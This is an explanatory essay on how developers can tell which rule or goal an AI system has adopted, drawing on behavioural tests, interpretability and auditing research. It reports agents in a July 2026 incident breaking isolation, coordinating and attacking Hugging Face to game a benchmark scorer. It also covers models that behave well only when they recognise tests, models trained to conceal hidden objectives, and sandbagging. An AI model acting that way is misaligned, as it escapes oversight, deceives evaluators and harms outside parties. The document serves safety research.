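A wrong answer could also come from a lack of skill. The system might be trying to report the actual wind but be unable to work it out from the rain and temperature. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in their main theorem by considering only *robustly capable* agents, which choose the best policy for their objective after any change in their environment. Real systems don't always do this, so the developer has to check the skill separately, for example by leaving out the gauge reading and asking the system to estimate the wind. If it estimates well without a reading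 but answers "no wind" when the jammed gauge supplies one, a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the error. If it estimates badly in both cases, the developer learns little about which rule it follows. The developer should also check that the system understood that the gauge had jammed.

### What three answers can establish

Suppose that a system that reports the actual wind would answer "windy" on 95% of these stormy days, allowing for some mistakes, and that a system that repeats the gauge would do so on only 10%. If the system answers "windy" on three different days, the evidence favours the rule of reporting the actual wind by

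(0.95 ÷ 0.10)³ = 9.5³ ≈ 857 to 1.

On days when the gauge works, both rules give each answer the same probability, so observing even a thousand of those days doesn't change the odds between the rules.

A single "no wind" would favour the rule of repeating the gauge by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 to 1, and would reduce the odds against that rule from 857 to about 48 to 1. The conclusion also depends on how plausible each rule was beforehand. If the developer had good reason to think repeating the gauge was 100 times as likely as the other rule, three "windy" answers would leave odds of only 8.6 to 1 against it.

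Multiplying the odds is valid only if the answers are independent pieces of evidence. Asking about the same storm three times in slightly different words mostly measures how consistently the system answers that question. Asking about three storms with different measurements tests the rule better.

The calculation also compares only the rules on the developer's list. Suppose that the system actually follows a third rule, which is to contradict any instrument that someone describes as faulty. This rule predicts "windy" on all three stormy days too. If the developer had started with probabilities of 45% for each listed rule and 10% for this one, and it predicted the answers as well as reporting the actual wind did, the probabilities would change as follows:

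| Rule | Before the tests | After three "windy" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Report the actual wind | 45% | 81.7% |
| Repeat the gauge | 45% | 0.1% |
| Contradict a faulty instrument | 10% | 18.2% |

The tests nearly eliminate one rule but make the third, unlisted rule more likely. A test on a calm day with a jammed gauge would separate the remaining two, but the developer would have no reason to try this without first thinking of the third rule or something like it. The developer can partly guard against this problem by varying the tests in ways that shouldn't matter under the favoured rule, which sometimes exposes rules nobody proposed.

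### What 300 tests without a failure can establish

Developers often want to know how frequently a system will break a rule, as well as which rule it follows. If it fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When a system passes all n tests, this bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 tests without a failure. A bound of 1% is weak for a widely used system, since it allows 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

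The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose the system fails only on one type of request, which appears in one in 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations has about a 3% chance of including it. The failure rate in ordinary use would be low, but someone who deliberately made that type of request could cause a failure every time.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

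These calculations assume that the system has a stable specification to find. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related assumption, which is that when capable AI systems fail, they do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. They usually ran the same model on each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

"Bias" here means systematic error, not inductive bias. It measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, while variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error.

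In the coding tasks, the researchers recorded which of several automated checks each attempt passed. The table applies their formula to three invented models and ten checks.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes nine checks and always fails the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each check 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Passes each check 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

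The top two models fail equally often, but only the first fails predictably. The last model fails five times as often as the second but has lower error-incoherence, because error-incoherence is a proportion.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but similar accuracy.

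The effect of model size was less consistent. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent when the questions were easy. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate a form of gradient descent on a simple mathematical function. With increasing network size, systematic error fell much faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the right target before they could reliably follow the many steps needed to reach it.

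Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average an email it has already sent with other attempts.

### Is there one specification to find?

For some questions, a system may not have adopted a single rule. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer changed in nearly every sample. A developer who saw one answer might conclude that the model accepts being shut down, while another sample could suggest the opposite. The developer can estimate how often the model gives each kind of answer, but has no single rule to identify.

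A model that behaves inconsistently between attempts could still be adopting a different unintended goal each time and pursuing it competently until the end of the task. In a LessWrong forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the study hadn't measured consistency within a single transcript, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what it had measured.

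Systematic errors can come from false information as well as from a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned a false fact, so the developer still needs a separate check for skill.

The discussion followed a critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which objects that a proportion doesn't measure the size of the danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the nearly perfect model would still be safer than one with systematic errors, because its unintended goals would differ between copies and over time. That is reasonable when the errors are the same size, but the proportion still doesn't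 measure risk. The researchers conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment and revised their blog post.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “hot mess” paper* challenges the comparison between shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Perhaps a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can justify more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whatever model was answering. The correlation between length and variety would remain, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes models inconsistent.

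The study's most important limit, for systems trained on ambiguous feedback, is that its tasks had clear correct answers. The researchers believe the training objectives for these tasks were close to what developers intended. They worry that if an objective were wrong, the resulting systematic error would come to dominate as models became more capable and their other errors shrank. The results therefore suggest that capable models can fail inconsistently at tasks they have learned to do properly, but they are weak evidence about models that have learned the wrong task.

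### Tests that a system can recognize

A system might behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it and less well otherwise. Every test it recognizes is then an ambiguous input, because a system that always behaves well would act the same way.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognizes as tests. The table compares it with a system that never misbehaves, after 300 tests without a failure.

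| Share of tests the system recognizes | Chance that it passes all 300 | Odds in favour of the system that never misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.05% | About 2,000 to 1 |

In the top row, the usual calculation would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the true rate in real use is 5%. Making the tests more realistic can therefore help more than running many more of them.

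Models recognize tests, and the problem has grown. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from misbehaving covertly. Covert misbehaviour fell, but the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced misbehaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Counting such mentions may also miss cases, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

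Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes a dramatic test for fiction and acts out the story.

Anthropic has tried to make its tests harder to recognize. Its auditing tool, Petri, uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and improved the methods for making them realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a measure of how easy Petri's transcripts are to distinguish from real use, and used it to test whether giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments made them harder to distinguish. A good score is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model under test may detect clues that the measure does not capture.

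### The July 2026 incident

Behaviour outside a planned test avoids some of these problems, but nobody chooses the inputs to separate rival explanations. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to solve in the required way. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

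METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents acted as they did. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

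Part of the evidence comes from a situation that happened to distinguish wanting the right answers from wanting a passing score. Within hours of making contact, the agents could produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. If they had wanted only the right answers, they could have stopped there. They continued because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. That belief explains why agents that wanted a passing score would look for information about the scorer.

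METR also used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
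| Resetting the program they had to work on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows barely differ. When the classifier had to pick a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, but METR cautions that the two were often hard to separate. An agent might have wanted earlier attempts because they contained answers or because they showed how the scorer had judged them. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

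It is harder to tell whether an agent was pursuing its own score or acting out of loyalty to the group. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others, which looks like loyalty, though several of them believed they could no longer pass and so had little to lose. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high. The agents may have been balancing both goals. They may also have been following a habit of cooperation from training, since a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

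The agents also often recognized that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned that it should continue because the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it". That suggests a conditional rule, such as staying within the instructions unless the task can't be done. Testing this would require comparing these agents with ones that had solvable tasks, but agents found the messages by looking for a way to cheat, and those that looked usually had impossible tasks.

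The large number of participants adds less evidence than it seems to, because about 95% of them were copies of one internal model and they read one another's messages. One persuasive message could have influenced hundreds of them, so the 700 participants can't be treated as independent observations. If they were independent and each favoured one goal by 9.5 to 1, the combined odds would be a number with 685 digits.

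For the same reason, the incident doesn't refute *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unintended aim, some for days, which looks more like systematic error than random failure. But their consistency came partly from communication, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured separate attempts. The incident shows that copies of a model can fail in a coordinated way, so inconsistency between separate attempts offers limited reassurance about groups of agents.

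Controlled follow-up tests could separate more of these explanations. Researchers could give the same model solvable tasks, remove the other agents, or tell it that nobody would score its work. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

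## Can a model's internals or its own reports show which specification it has adopted?

Behavioural tests compare only the rules a developer has thought of, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers have therefore also tried examining the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer and asking the model to describe its own behaviour.

### Three rules for parentheses

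In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

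| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Final test only |

Every network scored at least 99% on new strings like those in training. The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings that only the counting rule accepts. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of them, so these networks were counting. Another cluster rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires.

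The researchers had not expected a third cluster of networks, which accepted unfamiliar strings if they began with an opening parenthesis and rejected them otherwise. This rule would score only about 75% on strings like those in training, because it is right about every acceptable string but only half of the others. The networks did much better than that, so they must have used another method on familiar strings.

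The researchers suspect that this rule is left over from early training. It may help a network at first, and the network may then learn to override it on familiar strings without removing it. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to use the first-symbol rule earlier in training. Weight decay may remove the rule. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 ended with the first-symbol rule, while all 60 trained with it ended up counting.

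Depth also affected which rule the networks learned. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned towards counting, and the three-layer networks varied the most. Murty and colleagues had found a similar pattern for English questions, where networks of intermediate depth did best. Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but it favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two, so it doesn't always favour the same "simple" rule.

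Chance also had a large effect. In the most extreme case, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data moved a network's score on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. Many networks only approximated the nesting rule. Of the 270 networks, 28 rejected at least 90% of the test strings, and three rejected all of them.

### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

The researchers then tried to predict each network's rule without using the test strings, by looking at which earlier symbols its attention heads were using when it gave its answer. In the string "())(", the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones after the third symbol, so that position violates the nesting rule. Some heads consistently gave such positions more or less attention than other positions. If a head did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, the researchers predicted that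 the network would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. The method missed 32% of the networks that rejected most of the strings, because they had no such head.

For a stricter test, the researchers made predictions about held-out networks. The table shows how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 50%.

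| Basis for the prediction | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 85% | 73% |
| Five general statistics about attention | 88% | 75% |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 95% | 54% |

When the researchers had already trained similar networks, the training settings were more useful than a network's internals for identifying the rule it had adopted. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the attention heads still provided some information.

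The researchers repeated the exercise with 79 networks trained with Qin and colleagues' procedure to form English questions. They looked for heads that attended substantially to the main auxiliary just before the network began its question, and found them in 59 networks. Of those 59, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule, and 85% of all the networks that did so had such a head. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 were hierarchical, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. The head is therefore evidence for the hierarchical rule, but not strong evidence, because about two thirds of all the networks followed that rule.

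### Heads that work against the rule they predict

The usual way to test an explanation of a network's internals is to change the component it describes and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. The researchers did this by forcing every attention head to weight all earlier symbols equally, which erased any pattern in its attention.

The effect of erasing the attention patterns depended on the kind of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the nesting rule. Networks with these heads followed the rule less after the researchers erased the patterns, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends with more closing parentheses than opening ones, and otherwise attend to the positions that don't break the rule. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the erasure. The presence of a sign-matching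 head therefore predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the head itself made the network follow the rule less. Changing one head at a time gave the same result.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues don't know why these heads develop. Weight decay makes them more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol rule. They may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may help on familiar strings but malfunction on unfamiliar ones.

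This counts against the view that only causal tests matter. A researcher who relied only on them would correctly conclude that sign-matching heads don't implement the nesting rule, but might then discard a good predictor of that rule. The paper compares its approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers, a link that is useful even if hair colour doesn't cause the response.

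The results of causal tests can also depend on the inputs. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the test strings. Someone who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that networks contain backup circuits that can compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

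However, the researchers found this correlation by training hundreds of networks and testing which rule each one followed. A developer with one large model has no such collection, whereas a causal test needs only one model. The two methods also don't always conflict. In the networks that formed questions, changing the predictive heads made almost no difference to the rule, so the reversal in the parentheses task shows that such a result is possible but not that it is typical.

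### Persona features in GPT-4o

Meaningful components are harder to find in a large language model. The numbers it computes at each layer are called activations, and a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of features. It chooses from a very large set of features but uses only a few at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. Researchers work out what a feature represents by finding the texts that activate it most strongly.

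Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method to study why training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. They work at OpenAI and studied its model GPT-4o. Their search had three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice or insecure code. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
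3. They steered the model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most effective feature was the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

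When the researchers added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the models fine-tuned on bad data, misalignment fell. In both cases they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. Unlike the internal sign in the parentheses networks, this feature helped to produce the behaviour it predicted.

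The results support the idea that fine-tuning strengthens characters a model learned in pretraining, but they don't trace misalignment to a single feature. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with other features did reduce its accuracy.

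The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in that model, and the model had become more deceptive on other tests.

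This was a fairly easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they would have had to interpret all 100 to notice that these four mattered, and they couldn't have confirmed it by steering without some idea of which behaviour to measure.

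### Games with a hidden objective

Researchers run auditing games to test whether such methods work when the investigator doesn't know the answer. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to identify it.

Anthropic published a game of this kind in March 2025. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. In a later game with different models, however, auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than they could on tests of ability.

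Once people have played an auditing game, they know the answer and can't play it again. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's agents uncovered hidden goals in tests, and that the company uses them to help audit models such as Claude 4.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it carries out before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was a test of the easier case. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a method that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models would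 still clear both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49).

### AuditBench and its tools

The AuditBench benchmark, which Anthropic announced in March 2026, allows a more systematic comparison. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, arguing against specific AI regulations, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, so there are four models for each behaviour.

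An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool, in addition to chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
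| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads results from Anthropic's automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a second language model generated a varied set of prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than chat alone.

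Access to the model's internals helped only in some cases. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. When the concealment training was stronger, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

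How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received stronger concealment training. Text completion succeeded on about 85% of attempts with models trained on documents, and its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% with models trained on conversations. The gap makes sense if a model asked to continue a text tends to write documents like those it was trained on.

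Some behaviours were much easier to find with the right tool. In one group of models, the agent identified the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw that features related to AI governance were active, asked about specific policies, and succeeded in eight. The special treatment of Anthropic researchers was almost impossible to find by chance, since the model behaved normally with everyone else. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent could compare how the model treated such users with how it treated others.

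In both cases, the tool suggested a distinguishing input that the agent would probably not have tried otherwise, which ordinary behavioural testing doesn't do. Good suggestions still have to fit into an investigation, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often wasted the evidence. The agents never used the simple text completion tool in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which sent agents after false leads. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the program. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

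In the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter was surprised that training models not to confess had weakened the tools that examine internals as much as it weakened text-only tools, and considered this a significant setback for auditing by interpretability. Another replied that the result counts mainly against current methods, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. The second view seems right about the long term, but developers who must audit a model now have only the current methods.

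A commenter who had talked to the researchers said, in a copy of the same discussion, that chat alone did so well partly because some behaviours are hard to hide and partly because the agent gets ten guesses. An agent counted in the success rate may therefore have made one correct guess and nine wrong ones. In a real audit, the developer would have ten candidate rules and would still need inputs that distinguish between them.

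### Asking the model

The simplest way to learn which specification a model has adopted is to ask it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could sometimes describe that behaviour, although nobody had trained them to describe it.

In the announcement of the AuditBench benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report how often models with a hidden behaviour admitted it. Before any training against confession, models trained on documents did so in response to about 51% of prompts, which isn't very surprising, since the documents described the behaviour. Models trained on conversations, which contained only examples of the behaviour, admitted it about 9% of the time. The stronger concealment training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. A model's failure to mention a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have it.

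Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such reports more reliable through training. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each to have a different known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making spelling errors only when someone asks for a correction. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that should make any copy it is added to describe its own behaviour. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

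The important test of the adapter is on models unlike the ones it was trained on. On AuditBench, it led the agent to a correct guess 59% of the time, and it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. The paper compares the 59% with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses a model's internals. But the revised version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, the best simple tool, so the adapter's lead over it is much smaller than the paper suggests.

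The adapter also transferred to three other sets of models. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code, while behaving normally in plain English. With five guesses per attempt, the adapter's reports identified the problem 57.8% of the time, though they described only the willingness to comply and never mentioned the code. A replica of the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective game reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the model had not been trained on directly but had generalized to.

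The replica never reported the objective that connected all its biases, which was to get high scores from reward models. This omission is serious because a list of 16 odd habits might help a person guess the rule behind them, but might also fit several different rules, as the original training data did.

### False reports

The third set consisted of two models from the sandbagging game, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. The adapter made these models report some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. It made similar models that weren't sandbagging do so in 15.8%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is sandbagging. A single report would multiply the odds by

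33.0 ÷ 15.8 ≈ 2.1,

which raises the probability to about 10%. The developer could collect many answers and measure how often the model makes such reports. But two sandbagging models are too few to establish what rate to expect from the next one, and neither model described its actual behaviour accurately.

Shenoy and colleagues name false reports as a main limitation. A model that has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on still tends to report one of them. The training set also affects the reports. In one comparison, including models with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, lowered the rate at which the adapter revealed certain harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. The reports therefore depend partly on the adapter's own inductive bias.

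Some evidence suggests that the adapter draws out knowledge the model already has. In a smaller model, adding one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and such a change seems too simple to contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. The adapter also helped larger models more. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, while it stayed below 10% at every size without the adapter. The researchers don't claim that the models are introspecting in a strict sense, but a developer may not need to know whether they are if the reports are accurate.

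### Are planted specifications easier to find?

In all of these audits, somebody had planted the behaviour. *AuditBench* cites work by Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Simple methods could sometimes recover what the training data was about. A specification that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may therefore be easier to audit.

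The researchers tried to reduce the problem by planting behaviours in several ways. The results ranged from 51.3% to 22.2%, which confirms that ease of discovery depends on the training method, but doesn't show whether an unplanned specification would fall within that range, or where.

Shenoy and colleagues tested more directly whether their method depends on a hidden behaviour being a recent change. Their adapter normally learns from copies of a clean base model, so a hidden behaviour distinguishes the audited model from that base. For this test, they began with a base model that already had the behaviour, so every copy had it too and the adapter might have failed to report it. It still reported the two behaviours they tried in 8% and 10% of answers, less than half the usual rates of 22% and 26%. Without the adapter, the models never mentioned them. This shows that the method doesn't depend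 entirely on a recent change, but the researchers had planted these behaviours too.

Two of the earlier studies also involve rules that nobody planted. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues gave all their networks data that fitted both rules, and depth, weight decay and random seeds determined which rule each network learned. The networks' internals still predicted which one it was. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned, although the data contained no broad misalignment. But the first study used tiny networks and two rules the researchers knew in advance, and in the second, the researchers could compare the model before and after brief training.

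The objection could also be wrong about the direction. AuditBench trained its models to hide what they had learned. An unplanned specification might be easier to find, by asking or through ordinary conversation, if nothing in the model's training rewarded concealment.

A specification is hardest to identify when it forms during pretraining or a long period of reinforcement learning. The developer can't compare the model with an earlier version that differs only in its specification, and most of the successful methods rely on such a comparison. There is also no known right answer to check the audit against, so the developer would have to treat the audit's conclusion as a prediction and test it on inputs where the possible specifications would produce different behavior.
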